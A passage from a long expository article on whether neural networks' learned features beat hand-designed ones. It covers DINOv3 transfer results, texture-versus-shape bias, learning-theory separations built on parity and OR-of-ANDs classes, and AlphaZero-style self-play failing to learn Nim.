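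People still influence these features by choosing the images. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, learned from web images selected for their similarity to a few curated collections, including ImageNet's training images. DINOv3's images came from a similar process, but its developers did not list the starting collections. This selection may therefore account for part of DINOv3's ImageNet score.

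Frozen features are less useful when the images look unlike web photographs. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares a small DINOv3 network with one trained on ImageNet labels at marking regions in factory images. With both frozen, DINOv3 scored 62.4 against 62.0 on one dataset and 72.3 against 73.3 on another. Its advantage appeared only after the researchers retrained the whole network. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), a linear classifier on a frozen medical network scored at most 0.605 at detecting kidney abnormalities, where 0.5 is chance, and full retraining raised this to 0.840. Part of that gap may come from averaging each frozen feature over the whole volume, which would dilute the signal from a small lesion.

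### Is architecture feature engineering under another name?

Smerity, in *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering*, made much the same objection as Brooks, that deep learning had only moved the handwork elsewhere. Smerity argued that whenever a person imposes a design decision that the network could not have learned, "we're essentially hard coding a feature". The example was a video game screen that combines a view of the game world with a small map and rows of numbers. A convolutional network has to apply the same filters to all of them, which is wasteful. The problem is worse where people don't know which inputs belong together, as with the columns of many tables.

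Networks don't learn everything from data, because people design the architecture. The architecture determines which inputs may interact and which weights must be equal, while training determines what the features compute. In AlexNet's first layer, people decided that each filter would cover 11 × 11 pixels and apply across the whole image. Training then set the filters' 34,848 weights, which could have produced edge detectors, colour detectors or useless noise. In SIFT, people designed the entire descriptor, including the cap of 0.2 on each value in the normalized vector.

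*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measures the contribution of training by comparing DINOv3 with a network that has the same architecture but random weights. It uses linear probes to predict the positions of objects in test scenes from each network's output. For animals, which were small in these scenes, the $r^2$ was 0.87 with the trained network and 0.17 with the random one. For people, the random network reached 0.41, so the architecture alone provides some useful information. But linear probes could recover most of the information about small objects only after training.

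The same architecture can learn different features from different data. AlphaGo's convolutional layers learned to choose moves from the arrangement of stones, and researchers have since trained vision transformers to play Go too. SIFT computes its 128 numbers the same way whatever the task. Smerity's objection holds for the prior, since designers can exclude a good function by forbidding an interaction it needs. The transformer results show that designers can relax such restrictions when they have enough data.

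### Texture and other shortcuts

A learned feature can be accurate on the training images for the wrong reason. The best-known evidence is a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People shown these images mostly named the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, typically chooses the texture in 70–80% of such trials. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

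More recent work has weakened that conclusion. The usual score, given for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), is

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the images that a network classifies by shape and by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers scores 0.8, the same as one with 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in only 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers were neither. People often couldn't agree on what the textures were, either.

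In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from images. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

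However, by the researchers' own measurements, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the figures probably understate the role of texture. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same images. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images, so the images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, so much of the weakness came from training rather than convolution. Reliance on texture also varies by field, and Burgert and colleagues found more of it in networks trained on satellite and aerial images.

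An object's surroundings can also be a shortcut. Suppose a network has one feature, $o$, that detects cows and another, $g$, that detects grass. Every training image shows either a cow on grass or neither. A linear classifier with the score $w_o\,o + w_g\,g$ fits the data perfectly whenever $w_o + w_g = 1$. A slight penalty on the squares of the weights then makes both equal to 0.5, so a cow on a beach and an empty meadow each score 0.5. The loss can't correct this, because the two features always have the same value in training. The fourth condition fails even though the network has the feature it needs.

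The strongest self-supervised networks also lose accuracy when objects appear without the things that usually surround them. *Stranger Things* (2026) reports that, with frozen features and a linear classifier, this gap grew from 19.3 points for the first DINO to 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. DINOv3's gap fell to 6.0 when the researchers trained its classifier on images with objects pasted into new scenes and changed how often each kind of image appeared in training. The features had not changed, so they already contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects. The ordinary training photographs had led the classifier to rely on the surroundings.

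## Proofs: what learned features can do that fixed features cannot

Experiments compare learned features with particular hand-crafted ones, such as SIFT or HOG, and can't rule out a better hand-crafted descriptor, whereas a proof can cover every possible descriptor. Theorists have found tasks that a two-layer network can learn but that would require vastly more features if people had to choose them before seeing the data. They have also found that on parity, a simple task, gradients provide almost no information, though a textbook method solves it quickly.

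### How many features a class of functions needs

A fixed feature map is a list of $p$ features, $\varphi(x) = (\varphi_1(x), \dots, \varphi_p(x))$, that someone chooses before seeing the data. Training sets only the weights $w$ of a linear rule, which outputs +1 if $w\cdot\varphi(x)$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. HOG with a linear classifier has this form.

Nobody knows the right function in advance, so the list has to work for a whole class of candidates. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, give the standard measure of how long it must be. The dimension complexity of a class $\mathcal H$ is the smallest $p$ for which a single map works for every function in the class, with different weights for each:

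$$\mathrm{dc}(\mathcal H) = \min\{\,p : \exists \varphi\;\; \forall h \in \mathcal H\;\; \exists w\;\; \forall x\quad h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w\cdot\varphi(x))\,\}$$

Some very large classes of functions need few features. One example is the class of functions on $d$ bits that are an AND of conditions on single bits. Each AND can require a bit to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are $3^d$ of them. The sign of a weighted sum of the $d$ bits and a constant is enough to represent any of them. For example, $x_1 - x_3 - 0.5$ is positive only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. With 30 bits, 31 features cover about 200 trillion functions.

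A parity function computes whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. There are $2^d$ parity functions on $d$ bits, and the shortest list of features that works for all of them also grows exponentially with $d$.

### Wide networks that keep their random features

A network can learn its features in principle and still hardly change them in practice. Take a network with $N$ hidden units and random starting weights, whose output is

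$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x), \qquad a_i = \pm 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Suppose training needs to raise the output on some input by 1. If every unit shifts by a small amount $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the output rises by $N\delta/\sqrt N = \sqrt N\,\delta$, so $\delta = 1/\sqrt N$ is enough. With a million units, each feature changes by only a thousandth. For such small changes, the output is almost a linear function of the change $\Delta$ in the weights $\theta$:

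$$f(x;\,\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx f(x;\,\theta_0) + \Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\,\theta_0)$$

The gradient on the right depends only on the input and the random starting weights, so it is a fixed feature map $\varphi(x)$ with one feature per weight. Training chooses $\Delta$, which sets a linear rule on those features. Theorists call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. A kernel method predicts from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. A very wide network of this kind behaves nearly like a kernel method that uses $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ as the similarity.

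This depends on the $\sqrt N$ in the formula as well as on width. If the formula divided by $N$ instead, each unit would have to shift by about 1, however many units there were, and the features would have to change. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) points out that most practical networks also aren't wide enough for the kernel regime, and that their weights often move far from their initial values. The kernel regime is still useful as a comparison, because it shows what a network can do without learning features.

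### Advantages on particular kinds of data

The simplest proven advantage is in learning a target that is itself a single hidden unit, $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, with an unknown direction $w_*$ in $d$ dimensions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, cite earlier work showing that a network with one hidden unit learns this target from about $d\log d$ examples, or about 7,000 for $d = 1{,}000$. The error of the matching kernel methods stays above a fixed level for any number of examples that is polynomial in $d$.

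In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $w_*$, and the chance that it comes within 60° is less than one in $10^{60}$. A fixed list of random features therefore contains nothing close to the right one, whereas gradient descent can turn the network's single feature towards $w_*$. But the network has exactly the same form as the target, which helps it a lot.

The result also depends on how the inputs are spread. Kernel methods do much better if the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the answer. Suppose the target depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ directions, and the inputs have $r^2$ times as much variance in those directions as in the others. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that a kernel method then behaves as though the input had only

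$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max(d_0,\; d/r^2)$$

dimensions, and that it needs roughly $d_{\text{eff}}^2$ examples to learn a quadratic target. With $d = 10{,}000$, $d_0 = 10$ and equal variances, that is 100 million examples. With a variance ratio of 1,000, it is about 100.

They think images are like this, because most of the variation in an image is in its coarse structure, which also largely determines what the image shows. On 60,000 small pictures of clothing, kernel methods were about as accurate as a two-layer network. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail, which spread the variance more evenly, so the relevant directions no longer stood out. The kernel methods lost accuracy rapidly, and the network lost much less.

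Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a much larger gap for classification. Their targets are parities of $k$ bits out of $n$, with $k$ odd. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the $k$ relevant bits. In half of the examples, every bit is random, and no single bit is correlated with the label. In the other half, the relevant bits are all equal, so each one matches the label because $k$ is odd. Over all the data, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and every other bit has a correlation of 0.

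Because of this, the network's first gradient step makes the weights on the relevant bits large in a useful fraction of the hidden units and leaves those units' other weights close to zero. These units therefore respond to the sum of the relevant bits. With $k = 3$, the possible sums 3, 1, −1 and −3 have labels +1, −1, +1 and −1, respectively. Later training finds output weights that combine several of these units to reproduce this alternating pattern.

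A linear rule on a fixed feature map can also use the correlations, but it has no feature for the parity of those particular bits. Daniely and Malach measured its error by the hinge loss, which is zero for a confident right answer and 1 for an output of zero. Let the map have $N$ features between −1 and 1, and let the list of weights have length at most $B$. If $k \le n/16$, there is always a set of relevant bits for which the average loss is at least

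$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt N\,B}{\sqrt 2\cdot 2^k}$$

With $k = 41$ and $B = 1{,}000$, reducing the loss to a quarter would take about $6\times10^{17}$ features.

The guarantee for the network has limited practical use because it requires $k$ to be at most a constant times the tenth root of $n$. If that constant were 1, seven relevant bits would require an input of about 280 million bits. The theorem establishes how the two approaches scale, but it doesn't establish how well a network of ordinary size would do.

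Shi and colleagues used data that look more like real images. Each input is a combination of patterns, such as lines and rectangles. The label depends only on how many of $k$ relevant patterns are present, and each of these is correlated with the label. They proved that a two-layer network of polynomial size can reach any desired error, but a fixed feature map of polynomial size can't get its loss much below the probability that a given irrelevant pattern appears. This bound is weak if irrelevant patterns are rare.

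They also tested what the network's success depended on by making all the patterns appear independently, each with probability one half. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can then do even slightly better than guessing. Such an algorithm receives only averages over the data, each with a small error. Gradient descent on batches of examples is similar, since each gradient is an average.

A network seems to need an initial signal in the data to build on. Malach, Kamath and colleagues proved in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related kernel method already beats random guessing. The network can then turn that slight advantage into an accurate rule. Later work has made learning more efficient for targets that depend on only a few hidden directions, and *Neural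 Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) brings the number of examples needed close to the theoretical minimum.

### An advantage on every input distribution

All these results depend on assumptions about the inputs. In *Invited Open Problem*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether such assumptions are necessary. If gradient descent on a reasonable network can learn a class of functions under every input distribution, can a linear model on fixed features learn it too?

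There was reason to expect that it could, because Karchmer and Malach (2025) had proved a similar result in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*. If gradient descent on batches of examples learns a class of functions under every distribution, then a linear combination of random features can approximate most of the functions in that class. The number of features is polynomial in the number of training steps and the size of the network.

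An AI system for research in learning theory later proved a special case in which the raw input is already enough. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, describe the result, which covers two-layer networks without offsets, targets that change sign when every input bit does, and a very small permitted error. The main step is short. Since $\max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) = z$, such a network satisfies

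$$f(x) - f(-x) = \sum_j a_j\,(w_j\cdot x)$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$. If the network gives the correct, opposite answers on $x$ and $-x$, the left-hand side has the same sign as the target, so a linear rule on the raw bits gives the same answers.

The general answer is no. In September, Patel (2026) found a class that a statistical-query algorithm can learn under every distribution with far fewer queries than the number of fixed features needed (*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*). Patel's algorithm was not a neural network, but in October, Barzilai (2026) proved that gradient-based training of a two-layer network learns the same class (*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*).

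Each function in the class is an OR of ANDs. The input has $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits each, or $m^3$ bits in all. Each block has one AND, which can require any of the block's bits to be 1 or 0. The answer is yes if at least one AND is satisfied. With $m = 2$, for example, the function might be "$x_1$ and not $x_3$, or $x_6$ and $x_7$ and $x_8$". The learner knows which bits form each block but not which conditions each AND contains.

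A single AND needs few features, but an OR of many ANDs can need exponentially many. The functions can be written as a table with a row for each function, a column for each input, and the function's answer, plus or minus, in each cell. If $p$ features were enough, each sign could be replaced by a number $w\cdot\varphi(x)$ with that sign. Every row of numbers would then be a combination of the same $p$ rows, one per feature, so the table would have rank at most $p$. In 2010 Razborov and Sherstov proved that any table of numbers with a certain pattern of signs has rank at least $2^{cm}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Patel showed that this pattern, with plus and minus swapped, appears in the table for ORs of ANDs, so the class needs at least $2^{cm}$ features.

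Barzilai's network learns the class to an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ below a quarter. Its training time, measured as the number of weights times the number of examples, is at most

$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big)$$

As $m$ grows, the exponent $m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon)$ eventually becomes much smaller than $m$, so the number of fixed features outgrows any fixed power of the network's training time.

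### How one training step builds the features

Barzilai's training has two stages. In the first, each hidden-layer weight takes a single step of exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or stays put if its slope is zero. In the second, the hidden layer stays fixed while ordinary gradient descent trains the output weights. This second stage is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution.

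The hidden step depends on deliberate noise. When the program computes the gradient, it adds a different random number to each unit's offset for each example. A unit learns only from examples on which its output is above zero. Some units happen to get a large positive number on only a few examples, all with the answer yes, so those examples alone determine how those units' weights change.

Suppose one block has four bits, its AND is "$x_1$ and not $x_3$", and a unit learns only from the inputs 1001 and 1100, which both satisfy it. The unit has eight inputs, one for each bit being 1 and one for each bit being 0. Between them, the two examples switch on every one of these inputs except "$x_1$ is 0" and "$x_3$ is 1". The step therefore raises the other six weights by 1 and leaves these two alone. Any example switches on exactly four of the eight inputs, so the sum that the unit computes is now,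 apart from small random terms,

$$\text{constant} - (\text{number of the two conditions ``}x_1 = 0\text{'' and ``}x_3 = 1\text{'' that hold})$$

The unit now counts the ways an input violates the AND. Nobody could have put this counter on a short list of features beforehand, because it depends on which AND is correct.

A counter can also count harmless conditions. If the unit had learned only from 1001, it would count "$x_2$ is 1" and "$x_4$ is 0", so the input 1100 would get a count of 2 even though it satisfies the AND. Learning from more examples removes such conditions, and this works for any input distribution. Suppose the list starts with all $2m^2$ conditions, and the unit keeps learning from examples in the batch that satisfy the AND but have a count above some limit $r$. Each such example removes more than $r$ conditions from the list, so the unit can learn from fewer than $2m^2/r$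 of them. When none are left, inputs that satisfy the AND rarely have a count above $r$, given a large enough batch.

For counts up to $r$, the network still has to distinguish real violations from harmless conditions. A polynomial of degree about $\sqrt r$ can do this, and the output layer can build it by combining many counters with different random starting weights.

The number of units needed depends on the limit $r$. Noise rarely singles out a large group of examples, so getting a unit for the right group of about $m^2/r$ examples takes a number of units exponential in $m^2/r$. Building the polynomial takes a number exponential in $\sqrt r$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the two exponents are equal when $r = m^{4/3}$. Both are then $m^{2/3}$, which gives the bound on the training time.

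### What the proof builds in, and what it leaves open

In Barzilai's network, each hidden unit receives bits from only one block, so the block structure is built in. This doesn't explain the gap, because the lower bound applies to every possible feature map, including one designed by someone who knows the blocks.

The reliance on added noise is a more serious reservation. Barzilai sets the size of the noise, the starting weights and the network's width so that some unit will learn from each useful group of examples. This is closer to trying small groups of examples at random than to gradually adjusting the bishop unit in chess. It is not known whether ordinary gradient descent, without added noise, can achieve anything comparable.

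The gap also appears only for enormous inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and every unspecified constant in the two bounds set to 1, the bound on training time falls below $2^m$ only when $m$ exceeds about 300 million, and the constants in the proof are far larger than 1.

Dimension complexity is also a strict standard, because it requires the linear rule to be right on every input. Kamath and colleagues pointed out that a learner can usually tolerate a few errors, and that allowing them can exponentially reduce the number of features needed. They found a class on $n$ bits that needs at least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/4})}$ features for exact answers, but only about $n^4/\varepsilon$ random features for an average error of $\varepsilon$. Each function in the class tests ANDs on separate groups of bits in a fixed order, and the first AND that holds decides the answer, which makes the class closely related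 to Patel's.

Karchmer and Malach's theorem supports the same conclusion. Their argument also covers statistical-query algorithms like Patel's, so it suggests that random features could approximate most of the functions in Patel's class using resources polynomial in those the algorithm uses. The lower bound that Patel drew from Razborov and Sherstov's theorem rules out a short list of fixed features that is exactly right for every function in the class, but not one that is nearly right for most of them.

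### Why gradient descent misses a random parity

When the data contain no hint, learned features can fail completely. Let an input have $d$ random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be the parity of a randomly chosen set $S$ of them, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S}x_i$. Take a network with output $f$ and half the squared error as its loss. For any one weight, write $g$ for the slope of $f$ with respect to that weight. The slope of the average loss is then

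$$\mathbb E[(f - \chi_S)\,g] = \mathbb E[f g] - \mathbb E[\chi_S\, g]$$

where $\mathbb E$ means the average over all inputs. Only the last term depends on $S$, so it is all that the gradient reveals about the target.

This term is nearly always tiny. The product of two different parities is another parity, which is +1 as often as −1 and so averages zero. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

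$$\sum_{S}\mathbb E[\chi_S\, g]^2 = \mathbb E[g^2]$$

If $g$ stays between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 1. It has to be shared among $2^d$ parities, so the average squared signal is at most $2^{-d}$ and a typical signal is at most about $2^{-d/2}$. (Daniely and Malach's bound for fixed features uses the same sum, with a feature in place of $g$.)

For $d = 30$, a typical signal is at most $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003. An average over $n$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$, which is larger than the signal until $n$ reaches about a billion, also the number of different inputs. For $d = 100$, it would take about $10^{30}$ examples. More training steps don't help much either, because the weights follow almost the same path whichever parity is the target.

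A network with about $d$ hidden units can represent any of these parities, since each is a zigzag function of the number of ones. The first of the five conditions therefore holds, but the second fails because training can't find the function.

The signal returns if the bits are biased, as Karchmer and Malach note. Suppose each bit is +1 in 95% of inputs, so its average is 0.9, and the label is the parity of ten bits. The label's covariance with a relevant bit is then $0.9^9 - 0.9^{11} \approx 0.07$, while its covariance with an irrelevant bit is zero.

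Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs no such hint. Write the bits as 0 and 1, and let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, suppose the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0 \pmod 2$$

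Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3 = 1$. The second then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the label is the parity of bits 1 and 3. For 30 bits, about 32 random examples are enough on average, and a computer solves the equations in well under a second.

Elimination works because it uses each example exactly, whereas a gradient averages them. This also makes it fragile, because a single wrong equation can spoil the answer. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 300 equations are all correct is about $2\times10^{-14}$. Barzilai notes that specially designed networks can simulate elimination, but researchers strongly believe that ordinary networks with standard training can't learn parities efficiently. Exact parities also matter outside theory, since they determine who is winning in Nim.

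### An engineer is not a fixed feature map

The lower bounds for fixed features assume that nobody changes the list of features after seeing the data. Samuel's checkers program nearly meets this assumption, because its score was always a weighted sum of features from the same list, however often it swapped them. Stockfish's developers don't meet it, because they invent new input features as they go.

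On several of the tasks in these proofs, an engineer who studied the data first would need to write very few features. In Daniely and Malach's data with 41 relevant bits out of 656, the engineer could use 10,000 examples to measure each bit's correlation with the label to within about 0.01, and the 41 relevant bits would stand out with correlations of about 0.5. A single feature, the product of those bits, would then classify every input correctly. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a small feature map with zero loss exists for each distribution in their data, but that the map differs from one distribution to the next. For a random parity without noise, an engineer who knew Gaussian elimination would find the right feature when the network could not.

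The proofs therefore show an advantage to choosing features after seeing the data, whether a person or a training algorithm chooses them. They don't measure how long this would take a person, or how often the useful pattern is as easy to spot as a correlation with a single bit.

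## Nim: a one-line formula that self-play does not find

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players always have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each player can move only their own pieces.

Nim has a perfect evaluation function, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. Write the heap sizes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in binary and combine them with XOR, written $\oplus$. Each digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of heaps have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise. The result is called the nim-sum:

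$$s = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$$

If $s = 0$, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win.

The proof is short. A move changes exactly one heap, so it always turns a nim-sum of zero into a nonzero one. From any nonzero nim-sum $s$, a player can get back to zero by choosing a heap whose size $x$ has a binary 1 in the same place as the leading 1 of $s$, and reducing it to $x \oplus s$. A player who always leaves a nim-sum of zero will eventually leave the empty board, and so wins.

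Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 11. Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the eights column, and $9 \oplus 11 = 2$, so the only winning move is to take 7 counters from that heap, leaving 2. Taking 8 loses because it leaves a nim-sum of 3, and the opponent can then make the nim-sum zero by removing the heap of 3.

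### Four million simulations and the wrong move

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026. In the position above, the program's policy network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking 8. Its value network correctly rated the position after that move as lost, at −0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the game-tree search failed to find the winning move after 4,194,304 simulations, each of which follows one line of play down the tree.

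The winning move's share of the simulations was 1.56% after 64, 0.39% after 256 and 0.0015% after 65,536. In each case that is a single visit. By four million it had received about nine. To see why, let $Q$ be the average value found so far for a move, $P$ its probability under the policy network, $n$ its number of visits and $N$ the total for all moves. The search next examines the move with the highest

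$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n}$$

where $c$ grows slowly with $N$. If $P$ is tiny, the second term stays small for a very long time. A good value on the first visit would still have brought the search back, because it rated all the moves that the policy preferred as losing. So the value network had presumably misjudged the position after the winning move as well.

This game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and has only $2\times4\times6\times8\times10 = 3{,}840$ positions. A program that worked backwards from the empty board would solve all of them with far less computation than the search used on this one.

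The search corrected the policy's error when the policy gave the wrong move less probability. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the entire heap of 10, but the policy gave a 47.4% probability to taking 3 from it. After 65,536 simulations, the search ranked the winning move highest.

### Better results without better evaluation

The program's network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Zhou and Riis chose it because it can in principle keep track of a parity. The input was a 1 for each counter still on the board and a 0 for each one gone, with −1 between heaps. A layer with 128 hidden units fed both the policy and the value outputs. The program learned only from self-play, using 50 simulations per move for five heaps, 60 for six and 100 for seven.

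They measured how often the value network gave won positions a positive score and lost positions a negative one. For comparison, the last column below gives the accuracy of calling every position won.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network | Always "won" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Lost positions are rare because the nim-sum has to be exactly zero. With five heaps, the XOR of the first four is never more than 7, so for each of their 384 arrangements exactly one size of the last heap makes the total zero. That is 384 lost positions out of 3,840. The 90% is therefore weak evidence that the network could evaluate five-heap positions at all. (For six and seven heaps, the researchers tested 10,000 random positions, and the last column assumes that they drew them evenly.)

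With five heaps, the policy network's top choice was a winning move much more often than a random choice would be, but with seven heaps there was almost no difference.

The program's Elo rating still rose, quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it rose until about 420 rounds of training and then levelled off. These ratings come from games against earlier versions of the same program, which are likely to share many of its weaknesses. Every game also starts from the same position, so the program can win many of them by memorising a few good moves.

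Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish two measures of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. Taking both counters from the heap of 2 wins, because the players must then remove the remaining heaps one by one. A champion only needs to memorise that move. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of 2 is still there and some of the others are gone. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of single counters is even, and one if it is odd, so the expert needs the parity of up to a hundred bits.

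A rising Elo rating doesn't even establish that a program is a champion, since a champion has to beat every opponent and not just its own predecessors. In the starting position with seven heaps, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than an even share. (The third is to take 3 from the heap of 9. The paper lists it as taking 7, which loses.)

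In chess, search usually makes up for this kind of weakness. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a pawn ending that works like Nim with heaps of 3 and 2, except that a player may take only one or two counters. Leela's policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value network rated both moves correctly, and the search found the winning move after examining three positions.

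### Is the network to blame, or self-play?

The program could have failed because networks are bad at learning parity or because self-play gave it bad training data. Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments with five heaps to separate these explanations.

In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a policy and a value for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The policy table reached an accuracy of about 80%, roughly twice the network's. Self-play and search had therefore produced fairly good training targets that the network failed to learn from. But a table can't generalise, and it worked here because self-play could visit most of the 3,840 positions. The experiment doesn't show that the targets would be good enough with seven heaps.

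In the second, they removed parity from the game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. Whoever runs out of counters first loses, so the best strategy is to take one at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. This rules out a simple bug or an input format that the network couldn't read. It is weaker evidence about parity, because "take one" is correct in every position, so the variant would be easy even if parity were not the obstacle.

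A stronger test is to leave out self-play and train the network on correct answers. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) did this for positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters each, written in binary. Riis generated a million examples, each labelled with all of its winning moves, and used 80% of them to train an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 256 units. On new positions, the network chose a winning move about 8% of the time. Guessing the nim-sum at random from its 15 possible non-zero values, and moving accordingly, would succeed about 7% of the time. The network learned almost nothing even from perfect labels, so bad self-play data can't be the whole explanation.

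### Showing the network the previous position

Riis then trained a second network on the same examples but also showed it the position before the opponent's last move. Its accuracy on new positions was 54% after 23 passes through the data, 99% after 67 and 99.998% after 178.

In all of these examples, the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent changes one heap from $a$ to $b$, the new nim-sum is $a \oplus b$, whatever is in the other 19 heaps. The player then has to make a change with the same XOR. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. Since $5 \oplus 4 = 1$, the player can reply by reducing the 3 to 2, because $3 \oplus 2 = 1$. Matching the XOR doesn't always mean taking the same number of counters. For example, reducing a heap from 4 to 3 also removes one counter, but $4 \oplus 3 = 7$.

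Given only the current position, the network has to compute each digit of the nim-sum as the parity of 20 bits. With both positions, it only has to find the heap that changed and compute the parity of two bits. This greatly affects training because, as the proofs about parity showed, the gradient signal shrinks exponentially with the number of bits.

The second network still learned in stages. At 54% accuracy, it made 46,206 mistakes on the 100,000 test positions, and all but two were only in the lowest digit of the change. Riis doesn't know why the network learned that digit last.

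Like Stockfish's threat inputs, the previous position is unnecessary for a perfect player but greatly reduces the computation needed to find the answer. It helps only if the nim-sum was zero before the opponent's move, so the network can maintain a winning position but can't work out the first winning move from an arbitrary position or recover from its own mistake. The result also comes from a single training run with labels from a perfect player, so it doesn't show that self-play would discover the same trick.

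### What the circuit argument covers

Riis also proves that certain neural networks can't play Nim perfectly when given only the current position. The proof relies on a 1980s theorem that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute parity for inputs of every length if the number of layers is fixed and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length.

The networks in the proof have a fixed number of layers. Each unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs, some of which may be negated, reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The weights and thresholds are multiples of $1/D$ from 0 to $W/D$, where $W$ and $D$ do not depend on the size of the board.

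Every input that counts towards the sum adds at least $1/D$, and the threshold is at most $W/D$. So whenever a unit outputs 1, some group of at most $W$ inputs is enough to produce that output. The unit is therefore equivalent to a large OR of small ANDs, and the whole network is equivalent to a circuit of the kind that can't compute parity. Intuitively, flipping any single bit changes the parity, so no small group of bits determines it. To apply this to Nim, Riis uses positions with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 0 or 1. As in the champion example, one can read the parity of the small heaps from the winning move.

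The assumptions exclude most real networks. If thresholds can grow with the number of inputs, a few layers are enough to compute parity. The proof also doesn't cover LSTMs, because they take more steps on larger boards. The theorem describes what happens as boards grow without limit, so it can't explain a failure with seven heaps. Riis states these limits clearly and adds that his own experiments used ordinary networks that don't satisfy the assumptions.

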